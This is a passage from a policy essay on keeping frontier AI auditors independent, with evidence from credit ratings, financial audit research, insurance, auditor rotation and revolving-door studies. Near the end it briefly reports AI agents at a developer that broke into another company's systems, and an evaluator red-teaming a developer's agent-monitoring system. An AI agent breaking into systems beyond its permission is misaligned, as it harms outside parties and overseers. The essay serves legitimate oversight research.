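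The SEC delivered its study in December 2012. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, it set out the costs and benefits of three options: assigning rating agencies, changing an existing rule on access to information, or finding new ways to pay for accurate ratings. It recommended a roundtable as the next step. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff wanted more research before any decision. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 but never created the assignment system.

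The reform stalled although no one had shown that assignment would fail. The SEC had too little evidence to choose among its three options, and the law gave it wide discretion to delay. Legislators who want a regulator to assign AI auditors should write the assignment rule and its starting date into the statute. The FRONTIER Act leaves most questions about verifiers' independence to later regulations, which could stall in the same way.

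A more modest step would be to adapt the information rule that the SEC considered changing. That rule makes issuers of structured products offer rival rating agencies the same data they give their chosen agency, so that a rival can publish an unsolicited rating. A developer could likewise have to give a second, unpaid evaluator the same evidence that its auditor receives. The auditor would then know that a competitor might publish a harsher opinion. The competitor would still need funding, and a levy would be a good way to provide it.

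### Payment by an insurer

Under a compulsory insurance scheme, a developer could not operate without cover for the harm its models might cause. The insurer would inspect the developer, or hire an auditor to do so, and would charge riskier developers more. AI Frontiers argues for this over having developers hire their own verifiers, because an insurer puts its own capital behind its assessment. If the insurer misses a danger, it has to pay the resulting claim, whereas an auditor may only lose some reputation.

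Insurers have promoted safety before. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* notes that the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged building in brick and improved firefighting equipment. American car insurers later funded the institute whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design. However, many advocates of AI insurance also sell it. Staff of an AI insurance start-up co-wrote the Transformer article, and two of Brundage's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which is relevant when weighing their description of insurers as "natural principals for auditing services".

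Insurers care about harm only when their client can be made to pay for it. An essay in Noema explains that under current US law, a developer is generally liable only if it neglected a well-established precaution that victims can prove would have prevented the harm. Frontier AI has few well-established precautions, so many victims would lose in court and the insurer would owe nothing. An insurance mandate therefore needs to be paired with a stricter liability law.

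Insurers also lack the data to set a price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports an industry assessment that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of insurability. Nobody knows how often serious losses will occur or how large they could be, and insurers cannot see what their customers do with AI. One faulty model could also harm thousands of policyholders at once, whereas insurers rely on most customers not making claims in the same year. In response, more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage.

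The remaining cover is small compared with the possible harm. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS, and OpenAI reportedly cannot get more than about $300 million. If a hypothetical $20 million audit halved a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, it would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year and be well worth buying. But an insurer that owed at most $300 million would save an average of only $1.5 million a year. The audit would not pay for itself unless the insurer's limit reached $4 billion, and below that the insurer would sensibly prefer a cheap questionnaire.

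Competition between insurers can bring back the problem that insurance was meant to solve, because a developer that dislikes one insurer's intrusive audit can buy from another that asks fewer questions. A lax insurer that misjudges the risk will eventually lose money, but AI catastrophes may be rare enough for it to collect premiums for many years first, and the managers who won the business may have left by then. Cyber insurance gives some reason for concern, since CSIS says that it took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify that customers had the protections they claimed. A LawAI blog post, whose author works for the AI Underwriting Company, raises the possibility of AI verification likewise becoming box-ticking.

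Trout (2024) proposes a government programme that would avoid this shopping around. Developers of models above a set computing threshold would have to join and pay a risk-based fee for each training run, which Trout recommends basing on computing power. If the fee depended on nothing else, careless and careful developers would pay the same for runs of the same size, so it would do little to reward a good audit. The government would also have to resist pressure from developers for cheaper cover.

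CSIS wants licensed verification organisations to give insurers reliable information, and the federal government to backstop losses too large for private companies. This is more realistic than expecting insurers to replace auditors now, though the backstop would give insurers even less reason to worry about the worst outcomes. For now, insurers are more useful as readers of audits than as the only buyers. A developer could give its insurer the unredacted report, and the insurer could refuse cover or raise the premium if the audit wasn't thorough.

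### Government auditors

A government could also audit frontier AI companies with its own staff, who would not depend on those companies for business. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive, and a few large companies dominated. Frontier AI involves sensitive information and is dominated by a few large companies, and its risks may well be severe and uncertain.

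Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or touch on national security. Private auditors under public supervision could handle simpler model tests, most security checks and reviews of how the company is run. The comparison describes how governments have divided the work but doesn't measure which divisions succeed. The recommendation also leaves private firms to judge whether a developer's managers followed their own release rules. Developers have a strong reason to want a favorable judgment, so these firms need as much protection from their clients as the people who test models for biological weapons risks.

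Staffing is the obvious obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues report that at the start of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart had far less.

Public auditors can also face pressure from their own government. A government may want its AI companies to beat foreign rivals, or may depend on their models for defence. Political leaders can cut the budget of an audit office that repeatedly reports unwelcome findings. A levy would give the office steadier income, and a duty to publish its conclusions would make interference easier to see.

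Courts in Gujarat created private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Alongside the audit experiment, the researchers hired retired staff of the pollution regulator to inspect a random half of plants more often, which raised inspections from roughly two a year to four. In preliminary results from a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), inspectors caught more violations and threatened more closures, but pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The researchers thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from punishment. A government AI auditor would have the same problem if it could find a dangerous flaw but could not quickly reach an official able to delay the model's release.

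## Limiting consulting work and long relationships

Even if a regulator chose a developer's auditor at random and paid it from a levy, the auditor might still sell the developer consulting work or keep auditing it for fifteen years. Consulting can leave the auditor reviewing its own work, and a long relationship can make it so familiar with the developer that it stops asking questions.

### When an evaluator also works for the developer

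People who can break an AI safeguard are often good at building one, so a developer has reason to offer its evaluator other work. Suppose an evaluator designs a filter to stop a model helping with biological weapons, then audits the model a year later. Its testers are likely to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed the filter, so an attack they didn't think of could get past both the filter and the audit. Self-review also gives the evaluator a reason to keep quiet about any failure it does find, because reporting it would mean admitting its own mistake.

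| Other work for the developer | Self-review | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Designing safeguards | The auditor tests for the attacks it designed the safeguard to stop | Its testers accept a former teammate's explanation of a failure |
| Selling testing tools | The developer adjusts its model until it passes the tool, and the auditor then uses the same tool | The auditor trusts a pass on its own tool and does less probing by hand |
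| Supplying training data | The audit questions resemble examples the model trained on, so it scores well without being safer | The auditor assumes it already knows how the model behaves |

Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test questions without its consent. They also suggest planting "canary" data among the questions, which could later reveal whether a model was trained on them. Neither precaution helps much if the auditor has sold the developer a large set of similar questions.

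An auditor can report that a safeguard failed, and explain how, without doing the developer's job. If the auditor also writes the replacement, another firm should test it.

### What consulting fees did to financial audits

Accountants have argued for decades about whether consulting for a client harms the audit. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) sets out the theory on both sides. Consulting teaches the auditor how the client works, which should help it find errors. But the same knowledge makes the audit cheaper to carry out, so the auditor earns a larger quasi-rent from the client and has more to lose if the client leaves. Managers could also use a generous consulting contract to legally pay the auditor to stay silent.

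Three teams published tests of this around the time of Andersen's collapse. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used fee data from the proxy statements that US companies send to shareholders. They looked for two signs that managers had adjusted profits: profits that only just beat expectations, and large "discretionary accruals", the part of profit that comes from accounting estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain by the company's ordinary business. Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services showed more of both signs, whereas higher fees for the audit itself were associated with fewer of them.

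Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, challenged this result by adjusting accruals for each company's performance. The adjustment matters because customers may owe a booming company a lot of money at the end of the year, so its profit runs ahead of its cash. The company may also hire consultants to help it expand. Without the adjustment, researchers could mistake it for a company that manipulates its profits with a compliant auditor. Ashbaugh and colleagues also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. According to Quick and colleagues, consulting fees were still linked to the overall size of accruals, but not to accruals that raised profits, which are the ones managers usually want an auditor to let through.

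In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between an auditor's non-audit, audit or total fees and whether it warned that a company might not survive (a going-concern warning).

Frankel's and DeFond's findings could both be right, because they concern different decisions. An auditor might let a client stretch an estimate but refuse to hide a looming bankruptcy, because everyone would soon discover it. Frankel and Ashbaugh disagree about measurement, and Ashbaugh's adjustment seems a clear improvement. But even adjusted accruals are only a rough guide to what an auditor did, since managers can have honest reasons for an unusual estimate.

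Later research mostly found that non-audit services had no effect on actual audit quality. Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022. Of the nineteen on going-concern warnings, ten found no link with non-audit fees, four found that higher fees went with fewer warnings, and five had results that varied with the type of service, the auditor or the period. Tax advice often went with better audits, but most British studies linked higher non-audit fees with worse ones. An earlier assessment of forty years of research, *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?*, also found no "smoking gun" connecting the services to audit failures.

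These results are less reassuring than they look. The studies measure only the combined effect on finding and reporting problems. If consulting raised an auditor's chance of finding a breach from 60% to 75%, but lowered its chance of reporting what it found from 90% to 72%, the auditor would find and report 54% of breaches in both cases, and a researcher would record no effect on audit quality. Yet the share of breaches the auditor knew about and concealed would rise from 6% to 21%. Many of the studies also use data from after governments had banned some services, when the worst arrangements may have ended. However, Quick and colleagues note that journals publish fewer studies that find no effect, which biases the published evidence towards finding one.

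The evidence on trust is less ambiguous. Most studies in the review found that investors and lenders had less confidence in audits when the auditor earned high non-audit fees. Quick and colleagues conclude that bans can be justified as a way to protect confidence, but that the evidence does not justify them as a way to improve audits. AI auditors have little public record for outsiders to judge them by, so this loss of confidence probably matters more in AI than in accounting.

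Fee studies also provide little evidence about self-review, because they measure how much auditors are paid rather than what work they do. A $100,000 contract to design the filter on a dangerous model may compromise an audit more than $5 million of tax advice. Rules for AI audits should therefore start with the type of work and bar auditors from building, supplying or choosing anything they will later test.

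Rules can also limit fees for the consulting they still allow. The European Union's 2014 audit reform, which took effect in 2016, bans a list of services and limits fees for other non-audit work to 70% of the client's average audit fee over the previous three years. Andersen charged Enron $27 million for consulting of all kinds in 2000. Under the EU limit, if Enron's audit fee had been steady at $25 million, Andersen could have charged at most $17.5 million for permitted consulting.

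EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?* summarises research by Mnif and Bouassida (2026), who compared European companies' accruals before and after the reform. Accruals improved overall, but while the fee limit was associated with better results, the outright ban on services was associated with worse ones. Other things changed in Europe over those years, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it is still a reason to keep the list of forbidden work short.

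### New partners and new firms

Rotation is the usual remedy for an auditor becoming too familiar with a client. The company may have to accept a new lead partner from the same audit firm, or change firms. Supporters expect a new auditor to notice things the previous one had stopped seeing. They also expect auditors to take more care when they know a successor will read their work. Opponents reply that a new auditor doesn't know the company and may miss serious errors. An auditor who is about to leave also has less reason to keep learning about the client.

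In the United States, a company's lead audit partner must change after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) studied these changes in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, using confidential PCAOB data for 2008 to 2014. The data covered 3,300 companies and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. They found no evidence that audits got worse as a partner's term went on, and little sign of a benefit from a new partner's fresh perspective. Audit hours rose after a change, while fees fell. To prepare for the handover, audit firms had the next partner "shadow" the current one.

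Every partner in the data faced the five-year limit, so the study provides no evidence about what happens after ten or fifteen years. But it suggests that a planned handover does little harm. An earlier version, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found that changing firms was more disruptive than a scheduled change of partner, and more likely to affect audit quality.

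The evidence on changing firms is split almost evenly. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies of both kinds of rotation, of which 43 were favourable, 41 unfavourable, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. But 52 of the 80 studies that looked only at firm rotation came from countries that had never required it. Many of these used how long a company had kept its auditor as a stand-in for mandatory rotation. That is a poor test, because companies tend to keep auditors they get on with, and auditors may drop clients that look risky.

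Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975. Florio cites two studies of the rule that found a benefit and a third that found a benefit only for companies audited by firms outside the four largest. Italy later required companies' audit partners to change as well. Data from 2006 to 2012, when both rules applied, suggest that any improvement came from the new partner and show no extra gain from a new firm. Indonesia and South Korea each tried firm rotation briefly, and in both countries audits improved after the rule ended.

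The EU reform requires banks, insurers and listed companies to change lead audit partners after at most seven years and audit firms after at most ten, although member states can let them keep a firm longer in some cases. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied the "key audit matters" that European auditors report as needing the most attention. Federsel found some evidence of a fresh look after a change of firm, but less after a change of partner, perhaps because a firm's standard methods constrain whoever leads its audit. However, highlighting different matters does not necessarily mean finding more errors. According to EUTRUST, Mnif and Bouassida found that longer relationships went with better accounts, the opposite of what the reform's drafters expected.

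Changing audit firms can make the first year's audit worse because the new firm knows less about the client. Researchers who examined Dutch listed companies' accounts for 2012 to 2016 found that errors were more likely in a new firm's first audit. They thought the discounts firms offered to win large clients might have made the problem worse.

The United States considered compulsory firm rotation twice and never adopted it. In a study Congress ordered after Enron, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2003 that rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve independence and quality, given the cost of changing firms and the loss of knowledge. It advised waiting to see how the 2002 reforms worked. The PCAOB reopened the question in 2011 and received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed. It never proposed a rule, and in 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill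 to forbid one. The decision reflects a judgement about costs and considerable opposition rather than a failed American trial of rotation.

### Applying the rules to six developers

The best term length for an AI auditor depends on how fast it learns and how fast it grows too comfortable with the company it audits. Suppose a new firm finds 50% of serious breaches in its first year, 65% in its second and 80% in each later year. It reports 95% of the breaches it finds in the first year, and that share falls by five percentage points each year. With one-year terms, auditors would find and report an average of about 48% of serious breaches. The average would be about 58% with three-year terms, 60% with five, 58% with seven and 54% with ten.

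These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either rate for AI audits. But they show that changing firms every year can be worse than keeping the same firm for ten, and that the choice between three and seven years may matter little. If familiarity had no effect on reporting, the longest term would be best.

Changing auditors also requires a replacement without conflicts of interest, which can be hard to find even among the four large accounting firms. Suppose only three firms can audit frontier developers. If one audits a developer and the other two design its safeguards and supply its training data, the developer has no independent replacement. A contract or regulation could prevent this by requiring that at least one capable firm besides the current auditor do no work for the developer.

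Europe's experience gives little reason to expect that rotation will create more auditors. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, an abstract for a research seminar, notes that rotation gives smaller firms more chances to compete, but that the firms with the most resources may win the extra contests. In *A decade of EU audit reform* (2025), Thomadakis reports that the number of auditors and audit firms has fallen significantly and that the market remains concentrated. This doesn't prove that rotation was responsible, but an AI regulator should not count on rotation to bring in new firms.

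### Why a 10% or 15% limit may not work

Another way to reduce dependence is to limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues say that 10% or 15% of annual fees is the typical benchmark in other fields, but doubt that either figure suits frontier AI. Ghosh and colleagues (2009) note that in economic theory, an auditor's temptation depends on the share of its total revenue that comes from the client, which these limits cap, and not on how the client's fees are split between auditing and consulting.

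There are too few clients for a specialist with no other income to stay within the 15% limit. If it audited all six companies in the White House accord and charged them equal fees, each would provide one-sixth of its revenue, or 16.7%. If the fees were unequal, the largest client would provide even more.

A specialist firm could comply by finding other work. If each audit costs $20 million, the firm needs total revenue of about $133 million to keep one client at 15% of revenue, or $200 million to keep it at 10%. Its fees from all the frontier developers count toward that total, and it must earn the rest elsewhere.

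| Frontier clients | Each client's share with no other income | Other income needed for a 15% limit | Other income needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $113 million | $180 million |
| 2 | 50% | $93 million | $160 million |
| 3 | 33% | $73 million | $140 million |
| 6 | 16.7% | $13 million | $80 million |

If three specialists shared the market equally, each would have two developers as clients and would need another $93 million a year in revenue to meet even the looser limit. They would have to grow much larger, perhaps by testing AI systems for banks and hospitals. That might make them more independent, but it would take their few experts away from frontier audits.

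A large accounting firm would easily meet a limit on the share of revenue from one client, because even a $20 million fee is a tiny part of its total. But its lead partner might depend on the developer as much as David Duncan did on Enron. A strict limit could therefore exclude the specialists and admit a firm whose lead auditor is under just as much pressure.

Raising the limit to 35% would let a specialist with three equal clients comply without other income. But losing one of them would still cut its revenue by a third and could force it to dismiss staff, so the limit would do little to make it more willing to challenge a client. A fixed contract term that the developer cannot end early would protect it better, at least until the term is nearly over.

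### Substitutes for a strict limit

Disclosure is the least burdensome alternative to limiting consulting work and long relationships. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1, a set of standards for AI evaluators, already requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts, including financial dependence. A useful disclosure would state the developer's share of the audit firm's revenue, the nature and price of each non-audit service, and how long the firm and its lead auditor have worked with the developer. Quick and colleagues favour finer breakdowns of non-audit fees because investors react differently to different services. But disclosure doesn't remove the pressure on the auditor, and a reader who learns that a developer supplies half the auditor's revenue still can't tell whether the auditor softened its findings.

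**Joint audits**, in which two firms share the work and both sign the report, reduce dependence more directly. If three specialist firms cover six audits, with two firms on each, every firm has four clients instead of two. If the firms split each fee equally, each client's share of a firm's income falls from 50% to 25%. The developer can also replace one firm at a time, so the remaining firm still knows the systems.

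In a joint audit, a second firm may catch what the first missed or softened, provided each can publish a disagreement. If each firm would report a known breach 30% of the time and decided independently, at least one would report it 51% of the time. But both firms may fear the same client, so the gain could be much smaller. Each could also assume that the other had checked something, and more outsiders would see every developer's secrets. With only three firms, a joint audit leaves one available as a replacement. Joint audits seem most worthwhile for the most important judgements, such as whether a safeguard is adequate, with a single firm handling the rest.

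**Rotating only the lead auditor** keeps the firm's knowledge, and the American evidence suggests it does little harm. The successor can shadow the current lead for the last few months. If a small specialist firm has only one person able to lead such an audit, it could borrow a lead from another firm with no ties to the developer.

The rotation rule should cover the technical expert who designs the tests and interprets the results, as well as the person who signs the report. Otherwise, a firm could change who signs every five years while the same expert keeps running the audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work.

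## Handling staff moves and financial stakes

Rotation rules can remove a lead tester from a developer's audit after five years, but the developer can still hire that tester the following week. An audit firm can also hire one of the developer's engineers to audit former colleagues' work, and the engineer may still own shares in the developer. Nobody appears to have measured how such moves affect AI audits. The closest evidence is about accountants, credit rating analysts and government lawyers, and it is mixed.

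### Why a future job might soften or sharpen an audit

An auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to go easy on it. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call this the "rent-seeking" hypothesis. Under their competing "human capital" hypothesis, employers want expertise, so an ambitious official works harder and enforces the rules more strictly to demonstrate it.

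The prospect of a job with a developer can encourage an auditor to be thorough or lenient, and which incentive is stronger depends on why the developer is hiring. A developer that needs a good head of internal testing will want the auditor who found a flaw everyone else had missed, while one that wants an audit that reports few problems will favour the auditor who left the flaw out of the report.

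Auditors who go to work for a company their firm audits know which samples the firm takes, how much evidence it requires and which former colleagues give way in an argument. The company can use this knowledge to fix its problems, or to pass the audit without fixing them.

### Auditors who joined their clients

Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, studied company accounts for 1998 and 1999, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies that employed a former partner of their current audit firm as an officer or director had larger abnormal accruals (called discretionary accruals in the consulting studies). Comparing them with companies of similar performance gave consistent results. More of them than expected also just met analysts' profit forecasts, and fewer than expected just missed.

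Geiger (2002) sent the SEC a related finding while it was writing rules under the new Act. Companies that hired finance staff from their current audit firm had larger discretionary accruals than companies that hired from other audit firms or from outside the profession. An accounting background alone is therefore less likely to explain the pattern. Geiger supported restricting such hires but said the research could not test whether a restriction would work.

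In *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms* (Lennox, 2005), an executive counts as "affiliated" if they used to work for the company's audit firm. In 71.3% of cases an auditor had gone to work for a client, and in others the company had hired an executive's former audit firm. Companies with either kind of tie were significantly more likely to receive clean opinions. Affiliated executives were also less likely than others to leave after a clean opinion, which Lennox took as a sign that companies then valued the connection more.

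Some of those clean opinions may have been deserved, since a former auditor may keep better accounts. But any rule requiring a waiting period could miss the companies that hired an executive's old firm, because the executive could have left the firm many years earlier, as Richard Causey had left Andersen before becoming Enron's accounting chief.

Research on former auditors who joined audit committees is more favourable. UC Davis' *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni* reports that companies with a former partner of their current auditor on the committee were less likely to have misstatements or to be late in reporting weaknesses in their controls. They also paid lower audit fees and were less likely to dismiss the auditor. Former partners of the other large firms made no significant difference to audit quality, and the researchers attributed the better results to coordination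 between the committee and the auditor. A cosy relationship could also explain the lower fees and fewer dismissals, but it would less easily explain the fewer misstatements.

### Analysts and lawyers with an eye on the next job

Two studies found that analysts favoured companies they were about to join. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared rating analysts' ratings with those of benchmark agencies and found that analysts inflated their ratings of a future employer before they left. It found no evidence that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other companies, so general optimism is a poor explanation. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) found a similar bias in the profit forecasts, target prices and recommendations that share analysts made during the year before they joined a company they covered.

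Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion about 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who issued 24,406 ratings of securitised debt between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy using the corrections that a separate team at Moody's later made to the ratings.

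The banks tended to hire more accurate analysts. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average was 5.5 percentage points, or 78%, more likely to be hired. To separate effort from talent, Kempf looked at how the same analysts' work changed when banks were hiring more, or when colleagues who had started in the same year left for banks. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired was associated with a 38% to 44% improvement in accuracy.

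But Kempf also found signs of favours. Optimism about a particular bank's deal made that bank more likely to hire the analyst, although general optimism did not improve an analyst's overall job prospects. Kempf therefore prefers banning analysts from joining companies they have recently rated to banning them from joining any bank, because the narrower ban preserves more of their incentive to do accurate work.

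deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 58% were still at the SEC and 31% had left for private law firms. Where a case involved damages, the lawyers who later joined law firms had won more.

The difference was clearest for SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency. Compared with cases handled by lawyers whose future firms were in the middle of the range for this specialisation, cases handled by those whose firms were at the 75th percentile had 28% higher damages, were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and were 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. Some results were weaker for future specialists who worked in Washington or joined firms with many SEC alumni. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private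 firms showed no systematic difference.

The data could not show which companies the SEC had chosen to leave alone, and an official who wanted to do someone a favour might well do it when making that choice. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research inconclusive on whether staff moves weaken the SEC.

### What separates the findings

Much of the disagreement between the studies arises because staff left for different kinds of employer. The SEC's lawyers mostly went to firms that defend clients against the SEC, and those firms value lawyers with a record of tough enforcement. The analysts in Cornaggia's and Lourie's studies went to the companies they had been judging. An AI tester who joins the developer they have been auditing is in the same position as those analysts.

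It also matters whether a possible employer can see how good someone's work was. Moody's revised its ratings later, so a bank could see which analysts had been right. AI audits have no comparable public record, although the developer will know how good the tester was. A tester could therefore impress the developer with a brilliant private finding and then describe it mildly in the public report, showing a possible employer both skill and discretion. Neither hypothesis rules this out, and a study that measured only skill would miss it.

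In AI audits, staff moves are risky mainly when they are between an auditor and the developer it assesses. A tester's hope of getting a job elsewhere in the industry may even be useful.

### Audit firms that hire their inspectors

The PCAOB inspects audit firms, which often hire its staff. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) quotes the accounting researcher Steve Maex, who says significant hiring began after a string of weak inspection reports in the early 2010s. People also move the other way. A study by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that a large percentage of PCAOB employees had once worked for one of the four largest firms.

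Researchers at the University of North Carolina identified 104 people who had left inspection-related jobs at the PCAOB for senior posts at the 11 largest audit firms, and matched them with 2,361 inspections. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, a 2019 account of the work, reports that firms typically hired one such person in the 18 months after an inspection. A firm with 16.2 deficiencies, compared with the average of 9.2, hired roughly one more than that.

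Inspection results then improved, usually in the year after the hire. The researchers took the delay as a sign that the hires were training colleagues, since stolen inspection plans would have helped at once. Hiring people from the body that writes accounting standards brought no such improvement, so knowledge of the PCAOB in particular seems to have mattered.

In the published version, *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022) again found fewer deficiencies after such hires but no significant improvement in audit quality. They concluded that former PCAOB staff know how to perform and document an audit to satisfy inspectors, which doesn't necessarily make the client's accounts more reliable. Audit quality is hard to measure, so they may have missed a real improvement. Still, a developer that hires its auditor's lead tester could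 similarly end up with safety files that cover everything the auditor usually asks about and a model no safer than before.

### The KPMG leak

The knowledge that new recruits brought to KPMG included stolen inspection plans. After the PCAOB found nearly half of the KPMG audits it inspected in 2013 deficient, KPMG recruited Brian Sweet, a PCAOB supervisor. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), Sweet downloaded confidential inspection material while preparing to leave the PCAOB, and when he arrived at KPMG he told his new supervisors which of the firm's clients the PCAOB planned to inspect that year.

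The SEC alleged that Sweet kept getting PCAOB material through Cynthia Holder, an inspector who later also joined KPMG. Holder allegedly received inspection plans from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and was looking for a job at KPMG. Sweet, Holder and three senior KPMG partners (David Middendorf, Thomas Whittle and David Britt) allegedly reviewed the working papers for at least seven banks on the list. The misconduct ran from 2015 until February 2017.

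KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in June 2019 and admitted the facts in the SEC's order. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) explains that KPMG staff had revised working papers after issuing the audit reports so that inspectors would find fewer faults. The order also covered cheating on internal training exams, some of which an earlier SEC order had required. Staff shared answers, and some altered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, occasionally passing with fewer than 25% of answers correct. KPMG had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls.

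In March 2019 a jury acquitted Middendorf and Wada of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and in December 2022 the appeals court held in an unrelated case that a government agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property.

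In a *Motion Information Statement* filed with the Second Circuit in July 2023, prosecutors conceded that the inspection lists had only regulatory value and asked the court to send the case back so that they could dismiss it. The court agreed on 5 December, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Wada's lawyer told Law360 that Wada had "committed no crime".

The trial judge also threw out the convictions of four others who had pleaded guilty. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Ex-KPMG Partners' Convictions Tossed in Cheating Plot* (2024) reported the orders for Whittle and Sweet on 20 February. In Holder's case, the judge went further than the property ruling required by also vacating a conviction for conspiracy to defraud the SEC, as Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* describes.

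The ruling on property left KPMG's penalty and admissions in place, but it also left a gap in the criminal law. A legislature writing rules for AI audits could close that gap by making it an offence to misuse confidential audit plans, whether or not the plans count as property. An audit body can also protect itself by cutting off access to test plans as soon as someone starts job talks with a developer, logging downloads, and replacing any secret tests that person had seen.

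### Moves in frontier AI

Public biographies and official announcements show people moving between AI developers, evaluators and government in several directions. The examples below are all senior people, whose careers are easiest to trace.

| Person | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Barnes | Researcher at OpenAI | Founded METR |
| Paul Christiano | Ran a safety research team at OpenAI, then founded the non-profit where METR began | Head of AI safety at the US government's AI institute, 2024 |
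| Geoffrey Irving | Researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Senior research post at the UK's AI institute |
| Jade Leung | Governance work at OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the UK institute; the prime minister's AI adviser from 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US institute | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Miles Brundage | Policy research at OpenAI | Founded AVERI, which launched publicly in 2026 |

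None of these careers is evidence of bias. The US Commerce Department reasonably presented Christiano's OpenAI experience as a qualification when it announced his appointment, and some people leave a developer because they disagree with it. Biographies rarely include the details an outsider needs to judge a particular audit: whether the person worked on the assessment of a former or future employer, when any job talks began, and whether they held shares at the time.

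Embedded assessments, a newer practice, will probably make staff moves more frequent. Outside evaluators work inside a developer, with access to systems and staff much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had broken into another company's systems. The chief executives of both developers have since promised to host more of this work.

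Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously. This should help evaluators find more, but someone who spends a year among a developer's engineers also makes friends there and has a long time to impress a potential employer. The evaluator's employer could reduce the risk of capture by reassigning each person after a few months and having a colleague who works elsewhere interpret their findings.

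The paper lists cooling-off periods as one way to protect a developer's secrets. A clause written for that purpose would stop an evaluator from taking what they learned to a rival, but it might not stop the developer from hiring the evaluator, which is the move that threatens independence. Readers of an access agreement should check which employers the clause covers. If it bars evaluators from joining any developer, it may discourage good people from taking the work.

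### Shares that are hard to sell

Many frontier AI experts hold shares in the companies that once employed them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the audited company and disclose any indirect one, such as units in a fund that owns the company's shares. Other members of the team could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding every shareholder might leave too few qualified people.

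Suppose a tester owns $3 million of a developer's shares, and a critical report would delay a release and reduce their value by 2%. Reporting honestly would cost the tester $60,000. Disclosing the shares doesn't change that loss, so the exception for junior team members is safe only if the tester has no say over the finding that could delay the release. The shares can also bias the audit of a competitor, because a harsh report on one developer may raise the value of another. A tester should therefore disclose holdings in every frontier developer, including those the audit doesn't cover.

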